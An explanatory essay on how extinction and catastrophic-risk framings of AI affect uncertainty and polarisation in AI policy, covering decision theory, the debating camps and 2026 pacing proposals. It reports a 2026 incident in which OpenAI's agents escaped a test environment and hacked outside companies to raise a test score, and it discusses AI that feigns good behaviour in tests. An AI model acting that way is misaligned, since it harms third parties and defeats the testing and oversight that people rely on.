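# How catastrophic-risk framings affect uncertainty and polarisation in AI policy

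## What are a catastrophic-risk framing, deep uncertainty and polarisation?

A catastrophic-risk framing of artificial intelligence presents very large harm, up to human extinction, as the main problem AI policy must solve. Researchers, company heads and politicians have used it widely since 2023 in open letters, speeches and proposals for law. Critics argue that it combines many separate uncertainties into one imagined event and divides developers and states into trustworthy and reckless ones. Defenders answer that the stakes justify the framing. Judging the dispute requires some terms from the study of how descriptions shape opinion, the theory of decisions under uncertainty, and political science.

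### Framing

Framing is the choice of what to call a problem, and it makes some causes, culprits and remedies more prominent than others. Suppose a new AI model can find security holes in common software faster than people can repair them. One official calls this the spread of a dangerous capability and blames the developer who released the model too early, or the rival who copied it. The remedy is then to test such models before release and restrict who can have them. Another official calls it a failure of defence and blames the firms that sold insecure software and the agencies that never paid for repairs. The remedy is then to give defenders the same model quickly. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the first official will want a nonproliferation policy, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, and the second will want a resilience policy, which strengthens society's ability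 to absorb and limit harm, whoever has the technology.

The heads of AI companies had a similar argument in July 2026, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounted. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued on 24 July that open models, which anyone can download and run, give cybersecurity defenders more tools. Three days later, Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Axios observed that each man had his own theory of the danger and proposed a remedy that fit it.

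Psychologists use the word "framing" more narrowly, to mean describing the same options in different ways. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other was a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. When the programmes were described by the number of lives saved, 72 per cent of people chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described by the number of deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) lists this effect among the common errors of human reasoning, because people respond to the presentation rather than the content. Frames in AI policy rarely work that way. "AI could end humanity" and "AI could entrench a few companies" make different claims, so reacting differently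 to them is not a mistake. An experiment may well find that an extinction frame changes opinions, but that would not show whether the frame misled anyone.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

The best-known definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2013 article he applied the term to any risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Because the destruction must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation recovered, but a world dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow would, even if most people lived through it.

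Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Bostrom's wording but follows another philosopher, Toby Ord, in referring to humanity instead of all intelligent life from Earth. The difference matters for AI because if machines replaced people and built a flourishing civilisation, someone could argue from Bostrom's wording that no existential catastrophe had occurred. Ord's wording leaves little room for that argument. Policy debates mostly use the narrower sense, in which an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

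Catastrophic risk is the wider term and means a risk of very large harm to society, whether or not recovery is possible. Whoever defines the term chooses how large the harm must be. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Two politicians who both promise to prevent catastrophic risks from AI may therefore mean harms that differ in size by a factor of a hundred million.

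The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh separates four uses of it: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expected cost, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1 per cent of consultations, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the risk in the last sense is $5,000 per consultation. "The risk of extinction from AI" can mean the event or the probability, and speakers switch between the two. Calculating an expected cost would also require putting a number on the loss of humanity, for which no actuarial figures exist.

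### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases in which people can calculate the odds or count them from experience, as an insurer does with fires in thousands of similar houses. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others for such a count. An AI company can measure how often its chatbot answers a fixed set of medical questions wrongly, but it has no comparable record for a civilisation-wide loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

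Much of the laboratory research on human judgement concerns what Knight called risk, where probabilities can be measured. Pilditch explains that experimenters had people draw balls from urns or cards from decks because their answers could be scored against a right one. The method assumes that a probability distribution can express any uncertainty, which Pilditch describes as a strong and sometimes controversial assumption. Many statisticians accept it because they treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold even about an event that will happen once or never. On their view, it makes sense to ask for someone's P(doom), the informal name for their single probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Knight's followers reply that this number looks like an insurer's figure but lacks the evidence an insurer would have.

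Pilditch also names three ordinary sources of uncertainty: missing data, imprecise measurement and unreliable informants. All three affect AI policy. Companies keep some of their strongest models private, tests measure performance on artificial tasks, and the people who know a system best often work for the firm that sells it. These problems compound, since an official may be unsure how far to trust an informant's account of an imprecise test. Some of them may be impossible to fix for a given prediction.

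Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, went further than Knight. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), they defined deep uncertainty as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes how the system works, which probabilities to assign to the model's important quantities, and how to value the possible outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so a decision-maker acting for all the parties can face deep uncertainty even when each of them feels certain.

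**Disputed models.** Kasirzadeh sets out two hypotheses about how an AI catastrophe would come about. The decisive hypothesis is that it would be an abrupt event, typically caused by a system far more intelligent than people. Ord, too, thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and the erosion of trust in institutions, would weaken society over years until a modest shock set off an irreversible collapse. These hypotheses would lead governments to collect different data, since one that accepts the decisive hypothesis will monitor the most capable systems in the laboratories, while one that accepts the accumulative hypothesis will also monitor banks, elections and power grids.

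Researchers can disagree widely about how likely safety training is to fail in a system far more capable than the people who train it. Two researchers may agree on every step that would follow such a failure, yet one may put its probability at 2 per cent and the other at 50. Neither has a long record of similar systems from which to calculate a failure rate.

**Disputed values.** People who agree about the risks of AI can still disagree about how much delay a gain in safety is worth. Suppose everyone agreed that a ten-year halt would cut the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but would also postpone new medical treatments by ten years. Someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive would compare the 80 million lives the halt saves in expectation with the number of patients the delayed treatments would have saved. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction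 would prevent would see little need for that comparison. Further research on AI cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whose lives to count.

Analysts in Lempert's tradition respond by looking for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in many possible futures even if it is not the best in any of them.

### Three meanings of polarisation

Commentators who call AI policy polarised may be describing any of three processes. One is issue polarisation, in which opinions on a question move towards opposed positions. Suppose a survey asks people to rate their position from 1 (no limits on AI development) to 7 (a complete ban). If most answers lie between 3 and 5 in one year, and most are 1 or 7 a few years later, opinion has polarised on the issue. This can happen even if answers of 1 and 7 are equally common within each party.

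Partisan sorting is the alignment of opinions on a question with party membership. Take a hundred voters, fifty in each of two parties, and let half of each party favour strict AI regulation. Now ten supporters of regulation leave party B for party A, and ten opponents make the reverse journey. Support stands at 70 per cent in party A and 30 per cent in party B, a gap of 40 points where there was none. Nobody has changed their mind about AI, and the electorate as a whole divides fifty-fifty as before. (In practice sorting also happens when people keep their party and adopt its view.)

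Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing camp. Two people with nearly the same view of AI regulation can still each regard the other's camp as liars. *Affect, Not Ideology* (Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, 2012) studied affective polarisation in American survey data, using questions unrelated to policy, such as how warmly people feel towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, or how they would feel if their child married one of its supporters.

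Evidence for one of these processes is therefore not evidence for another. A widening gap between Republicans and Democrats in a poll about AI may reflect only sorting. A quarrel between two billionaires on social media suggests affective polarisation only between the two of them. The processes also have different consequences. Sorting makes it more likely that a new government will repeal its predecessor's AI law, while affective polarisation leads people to reject a proposal because of who made it.

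### How extinction entered AI policy

Warnings about intelligent machines are much older than the present debate. Kasirzadeh traces them from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing in 1950 to Bostrom's work after 2000. They entered everyday politics in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation under the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking AI laboratories to pause the training of the most advanced systems for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter warned of propaganda and job automation as well as loss of control, so extinction was only part of its case. Its closing paragraph said that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and looked forward to "a long AI summer"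 in which people would enjoy the systems they already had.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that on 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the heads of the leading AI companies: Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

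The organisers said in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to move existential risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* added a second aim, to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The statement's brevity helped with both aims, because its single sentence contains no mechanism, probability, date or policy, and people who disagreed about all four could sign it. A remedy appeared only in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, in which its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the level of effort that countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

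On 13 September 2023, less than four months after the sentence on extinction risk was published, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, read it out in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She also proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. The Commission had drafted its AI Act two years earlier, so the extinction framing gave it another argument for regulation it had already begun.

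### The camps in 2026

By June 2023, the debate already had "at least three extremes", according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023): people who wanted to ward off doomsday; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build as fast as possible; and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, who was hostile to both the industry and the doomsday story.

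Three years later, some newsrooms still divided the debate into two camps. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), published on 15 September, opened with Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Huang, who calls the idea nonsense. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published the same day, used similar labels but described three camps. Its "doomers" included Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. Its accelerationists included Andreessen, Huang, the former White House adviser David Sacks and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. It placed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle camp that talks about safety while continuing to build AI.

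These labels can group together people who disagree. Amodei and Yudkowsky share a camp, although Amodei's company builds the kind of system that Yudkowsky expects to be fatal. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, but Amodei now counted as a doomer, while the companies of Altman and Hassabis belonged to the middle. The camps did not match the political parties either. According to eNCA, Andreessen and his allies fund political committees that support both Republicans and Democrats, and Anthropic leads an effort to match their spending. Accelerationists are still openly hostile, speaking of a doomsday "cult" and accusing its members of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

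Other journalists described a wider range of positions. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, presented the debate as many competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. The illustration showed Amodei, Hinton and Sacks alongside the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In a June interview with Qureshi (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", a group missing from AFP's three camps, who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. This complaint does not depend on AI posing any risk of extinction. In the United States, the populists have mostly protested and voted against data centres, though a few people have turned to violence, with a petrol bomb attack on Altman's house and gunfire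 at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

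## Why do some people put extinction at the centre of AI policy?

People who put extinction at the centre of AI policy start from the fact that it is irreversible. Engineers and governments usually learn to manage a dangerous technology from its failures. After an air crash, investigators examine the wreckage, manufacturers change the design, and later passengers are safer. Nobody could learn from an event that killed everyone, so the builders of a system capable of causing extinction would have to make it safe at the first attempt.

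Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built much of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on this point. They divide AI development into the time before a system could kill everyone if it tried and the time after. Developers can experiment in the first period, but their safety methods must work in the second, on a system more capable than any they have tested. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve for repair. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first attempt to fail because developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and so cannot choose exactly which goals a system acquires.

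Waiting for better evidence, the usual response to uncertainty, works only if a clear warning comes in time. A system with goals its developers did not intend would serve those goals best by behaving well in tests, so good test results might be weak evidence of safety. AI could also advance too quickly for any response to keep up, particularly under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

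An incident in 2026 can support either view of how much warning to expect. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Nobody was hurt, which suggests that useful warnings can precede disasters. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. If he is right, there was very little time to act on the warning.

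People who accept these steps conclude that even a modest probability of extinction justifies acting early.

### Why high stakes lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applied an ordinary rule of safety to extinction risk from AI: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He took an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency-room doctors examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing one heart attack could kill a patient. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. In each case the burden of proof depends on which error does more harm. Dismissing a real risk of extinction would do far more harm than investigating an imaginary one, so Price puts the heavier burden on those who would set the risk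 aside. He was answering a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that had dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering, and he argued that the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to be so certain.

His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected to waiting for warmer weather, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

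For AI, Price suggests a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident in ten million flights. He calls this "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. The limit is less extreme than it looks, because a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 800 expected deaths. However, Price does not specify whether it applies to each new AI model or to AI as a whole. A thousand models that each exactly met the limit would together carry a risk of about one in ten thousand.

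If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone could block anything by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a mugger talks the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable and that any practical answer must rely on experts to separate serious warnings from idle ones. But he argues that it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". This reply makes his case depend on the experts' numbers being roughly right, as well as on the size of the stakes.

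### An example with numbers

Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and completely removes a risk of losing 1,000. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the expected loss is 1,000 × *p*, so the precaution is worth taking whenever *p* is above 0.5 per cent, even if the catastrophe is unlikely. If informed people's estimates of *p* ran from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent, the precaution would be worth taking on some estimates but not on others.

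| Probability of the loss | Expected loss | Net gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | −4.9 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 15 |
| 10% | 100 | 95 |

The precaution saves twenty times what it costs at the top of the range, but costs fifty times what it saves at the bottom. The argument is therefore strong across much of the range, but it requires some idea of where the true value lies, and people dispute whether anyone can have that for AI.

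The threshold also depends on the cost of the precaution. A monitoring programme that cost 0.05 and removed the same risk would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.005 per cent, while a long worldwide ban that cost 200 would be worthwhile only above 20 per cent. Price's low bar is for taking a risk seriously, and it supports low-cost precautions much more readily than high-cost ones. Two people who both put extinction first can still want different laws if one thinks its probability is 2 per cent and the other thinks it is 90 per cent.

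A larger loss, by contrast, lowers the probability needed to justify a precaution. Someone who counts all the people who might have lived in future centuries could put the loss at a million units instead of 1,000, and the threshold for the first precaution would fall to 0.0005 per cent. As the assumed loss grows, the probability matters less, until the argument becomes the mugging that Price was trying to avoid.

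Waiting can be the better choice under the same figures. Suppose the probability of the loss is 2 per cent, and people could wait for a clear warning and then take the same precaution at the same cost, with no false alarms. If a warning would come in time in nine out of ten cases where the danger is real, the expected cost of waiting is 2 per cent of (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 2.1, which is less than the 5 it costs to act now. If a warning would come in time in only half of those cases, waiting costs about 10 and acting now is better. The two options cost the same when the chance of a timely warning is about 75 per cent. People who agree on both the stakes and the probability can therefore disagree about acting early because they expect different amounts of warning.

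### The case for saying it bluntly

Soares (2025) rejects the argument from small probabilities. In the discussion below his essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he wrote that people do real damage when they ask for attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". He claimed that almost nobody who has studied the question thinks the chance is that small, although other participants replied that they knew of informed sceptics who put it at around 1 per cent or below. He would rather tell people that, on his model, AI is their most likely cause of death. Unlike Price, who asks readers to take extinction seriously even if they doubt it will happen, Soares asks them to believe that it probably will unless humanity changes course.

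The essay is about how people who already hold such beliefs should talk about them, particularly in Washington. Soares argues that softened warnings direct attention to the wrong problem. He recalls a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest of them said only that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official expressed more worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) wiping out humanity, and said this could start within three years.

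Soares also thinks that softened warnings sound evasive. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In Soares's summary, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. Afterwards, one of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares drew the opposite lesson, pointing to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who talked about AI regulation as a burden on innovation or a gift to established companies. He argued that anyone who truly believed everyone would die would ask for more than a yearly report, and that listeners notice the mismatch.

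He admits that the bill's failure is consistent with both explanations and so doesn't favour either. His other evidence is the praise that public figures gave the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. That is a good result for a book with such a title. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and several of the other endorsers had some personal connection to his and Yudkowsky's circle. Praising a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a treaty. The evidence shows that eminent people can take blunt speakers seriously, but not that blunt talk gets laws passed.

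Soares distinguishes bluntness from rudeness or false certainty. He suggests that speakers politely tell a senator what they believe and offer to discuss the reasons. One participant in the discussion objected to his advice to present the danger as obvious, because listeners who do not find it obvious may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid and keep their real objections to themselves. Soares replied that he was not asking anyone to pretend, only to stop hiding the main point behind arguments over whether the probability is 25 or 90 per cent.

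### Pacing instead of a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence everywhere, with governments monitoring the large stocks of chips that such work requires. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement whose signatories called for a slightly less absolute prohibition, to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported it. In 2026 many people inside the AI companies accepted much of the same reasoning about loss of control but asked for different policies.

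On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (full text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

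*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted to be able to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", leaving open whether anyone should do so. That allowed people with very different expectations to sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. In a tally reproduced by Mowshowitz, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, though they included several chief scientists.

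The 2026 letter proposed a remedy, which the 2023 statement on extinction had not done, but it did not use the word "extinction". Soares criticised this omission in a clause-by-clause review. The letter's opening sentence said that a better future was "not guaranteed", which he thought was a strange way to describe a dispute over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2 to 20 per cent or above 90. He wrote that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz, who shares many of his fears, defended the vague wording as necessary to get so many important signatures.

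In September, some of the lawmakers behind state AI safety laws took a firmer position than the employees had. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and they called on the companies to start working together.

The same month, Amodei, who had signed the July letter, published the first of two essays on pacing. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the OpenAI incident showed how a large group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed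 that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so trying to make them safe was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This qualifies the argument for acting early, because a delay improves safety only if researchers can use the time, and they may be able to use it better once they have dangerous systems to study. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such systems may arrive too shortly before the ones that nobody can correct.

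In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the chance depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology, and that good choices could make it very small. On that view, a single probability of catastrophe is incomplete without the policy it assumes. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

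Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises the five rules that Amodei wants in law for companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they began to train it, when they began to use it internally, and before they released it. Government or licensed private testers could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. They could not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

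Amodei would also consider limiting the computing power available for AI research, but he prefers to block training that lacks matching safeguards because this rewards companies for making their technology safer, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

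A ban would stop development until someone showed that it was safe to continue. Under the July letter, development would continue until someone decided to slow it, and under Amodei's thresholds each new model would need its own justification. The thresholds could come close to a ban, since a law that tied capability to safety would stop the most advanced training while safety research made no progress.

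Pacing can vary widely in the length of the waiting period. Amodei wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days at first, but Anthropic is voluntarily adopting 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to pressure from competition and investors. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Häggström, who wants companies to stop outright, calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days, if six generations of models separate the present from the point of no return and nothing advances during the waits. On the same assumptions, the legal version would add 12 to 18 months, which falls within the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

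### When precaution has its own risks

The precaution in the example has so far only required a sacrifice, but real precautions also create dangers of their own. Slower AI may mean slower medical progress, which matters personally to Amodei because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slowing AI may also shift a danger instead of removing it. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that if the United States paused and China did not, the risk of AI systems harming humanity might be no smaller, because Chinese models would eventually overtake American ones and pose the risk instead.

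A small change to the figures shows how much this matters. Suppose runaway AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and a pause would halve that chance, for an expected gain of 10, but cause a loss of 5 itself. Suppose the pause would also add 0.6 percentage points to the chance that a rival state gains permanent control of the world, also counted as a loss of 1,000. That reduces the gain by 6 to 4, which is less than the loss of 5, so the pause is no longer worthwhile. If it added only 0.4 points, the gain would be 6 and the pause would be worthwhile again. The decision depends on a difference of 0.2 percentage points, far less than anyone could measure.

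A permanent world dictatorship also meets the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, so people who fear one can make the same argument from irreversibility. Vance did something like this when an interviewer asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." On this argument, such a defeat could not be reversed, so a modest probability of it would justify early action, but the action would be to develop AI faster. Others fear that the institutions enforcing a worldwide halt could themselves become a tyranny that nobody could remove. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some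 risk.

Price's comparison of errors is harder to apply here because he weighed a catastrophic mistake against a tolerable one. If wrongly pausing and wrongly continuing could both be irreversible, the burden of proof no longer falls clearly on either side.

Supporters of an international agreement answer that it would reduce both dangers, since no country would have to slow down alone. That depends on whether governments could verify compliance, which Amodei expects to be difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the Chinese government could not use one to rule the world, and whoever won the race would die along with everyone else. On their view, there is no need to weigh Chinese domination against extinction. That risk still matters to anyone who, like Amodei, thinks a careful developer could probably keep control. He therefore wants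 to slow American companies while tightening the export controls that hold China back.

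## Does the framing merge different uncertainties into one catastrophe?

The usual case for acting early starts from the probability of catastrophe. Some critics object to using a single number for this, whatever its size. They argue that "the risk of extinction from AI" covers at least six questions, and that people who use the phrase tend to answer them all at once.

| Question | What people disagree about | A policy aimed at it |
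|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether AI will surpass people at research, planning and persuasion | Regular tests of the strongest models |
| Speed | Whether that would take months or decades | Waiting periods between generations of models |
| Motives | Whether AI systems would pursue goals that nobody gave them | Research on how training shapes a model's goals |
| Misuse | Whether criminals or governments would use AI to kill on a large scale | Limits on access, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
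| Institutions | Whether courts, markets and elections would keep working | Stress tests for banks, power grids and election offices |
| Recovery | Whether survivors could rebuild afterwards | Stores of food, and equipment that works without computers |

Nobody is an expert on all of these questions. An engineer who can judge how fast models are improving has no special knowledge of whether a country could restart its farms and power stations after a collapse.

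Readers also can't tell from a single probability how the person who gave it answered each of the questions. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI systems far more capable than people are 90 per cent likely this century, that such systems would have a 20 per cent chance of escaping control, and that humanity would then have a 55 per cent chance of never recovering. Multiplying these gives a P(doom) of about 10 per cent. A colleague who agrees about the chance of recovery, but thinks such systems are only 20 per cent likely and would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping control, gets the same result. If a company then built such a system, the researcher's P(doom) would rise to 11 per cent and the colleague's to almost 50 per cent.

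### Two people who both say 10 per cent

Ada and Ben also have a P(doom) of 10 per cent each. Ada gives 9 of her 10 percentage points to a sudden loss of control over AI and 1 to a slow decay of institutions. Ben does the reverse, because he expects AI to weaken courts, markets and public trust over decades, until society cannot survive a shock.

Their government can afford one new programme. It could put inspectors inside AI laboratories and give them the power to stop a training run, which would halve the chance of a sudden loss of control. Or it could run stress tests on banks, power grids and election offices and repair whatever failed, which would halve the chance of slow decay. Ada should prefer the inspectors and Ben the stress tests, because each would gain very little from the other's choice.

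Inspections could harm the institutions Ben worries about. Suppose only three large companies could afford to comply, and their power raised the chance of slow decay by a fifth. Ada would still want the inspectors, but Ben would be better off with no new policy.

| Policy | Ada's P(doom) | Ben's P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 10% | 10% |
| Laboratory inspectors | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Institutional stress tests | 9.5% | 5.5% |
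| Inspectors, with power concentrated in three companies | 5.7% | 11.3% |

Ada and Ben would also revise their estimates in response to different evidence. If researchers found a reliable way to correct a misbehaving model, Ada could cut her estimate sharply while Ben hardly changed his. A pollster who asked only for the total would conclude that they agreed.

### How a gradual catastrophe would work

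Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is a detailed version of what Ben expects. In its scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in the news, and automated trading has made markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe officials riot, governments absorbed in their own crises fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society not already weakened in these ways might have survived the same cyberattack. The scenario does not require a superintelligence or any AI system with the goal of harming humanity.

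Kasirzadeh illustrates the decisive hypothesis with Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes over computers to plan better, uses its better plans to take over factories and power stations, and becomes harder to stop with every gain. All the damage has one source, so a government that controlled that source would prevent all of it. In the 2040 scenario, the danger comes from the combined effects of many sources.

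Kasirzadeh concludes that decisive risks need centralised control, much like that used for nuclear nonproliferation, while accumulative risks need a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. The paper recommends both. That would satisfy Ada and Ben if the government could afford both and central control did not concentrate power, as Ben fears it would.

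The weakest step in the scenario is the last one, from collapse to irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing the spread and economic effects of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can cross the world in weeks, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Someone could therefore accept nearly all of the accumulative hypothesis and still classify the result as a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one.

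### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that some of the merging of uncertainties happens in the definition of existential risk itself. Besides extinction, Bostrom's definition covers a failure to reach "technological maturity", his term for the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. A billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might also count.

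Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause over the next century. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, which is only one of the outcomes Ord counted.

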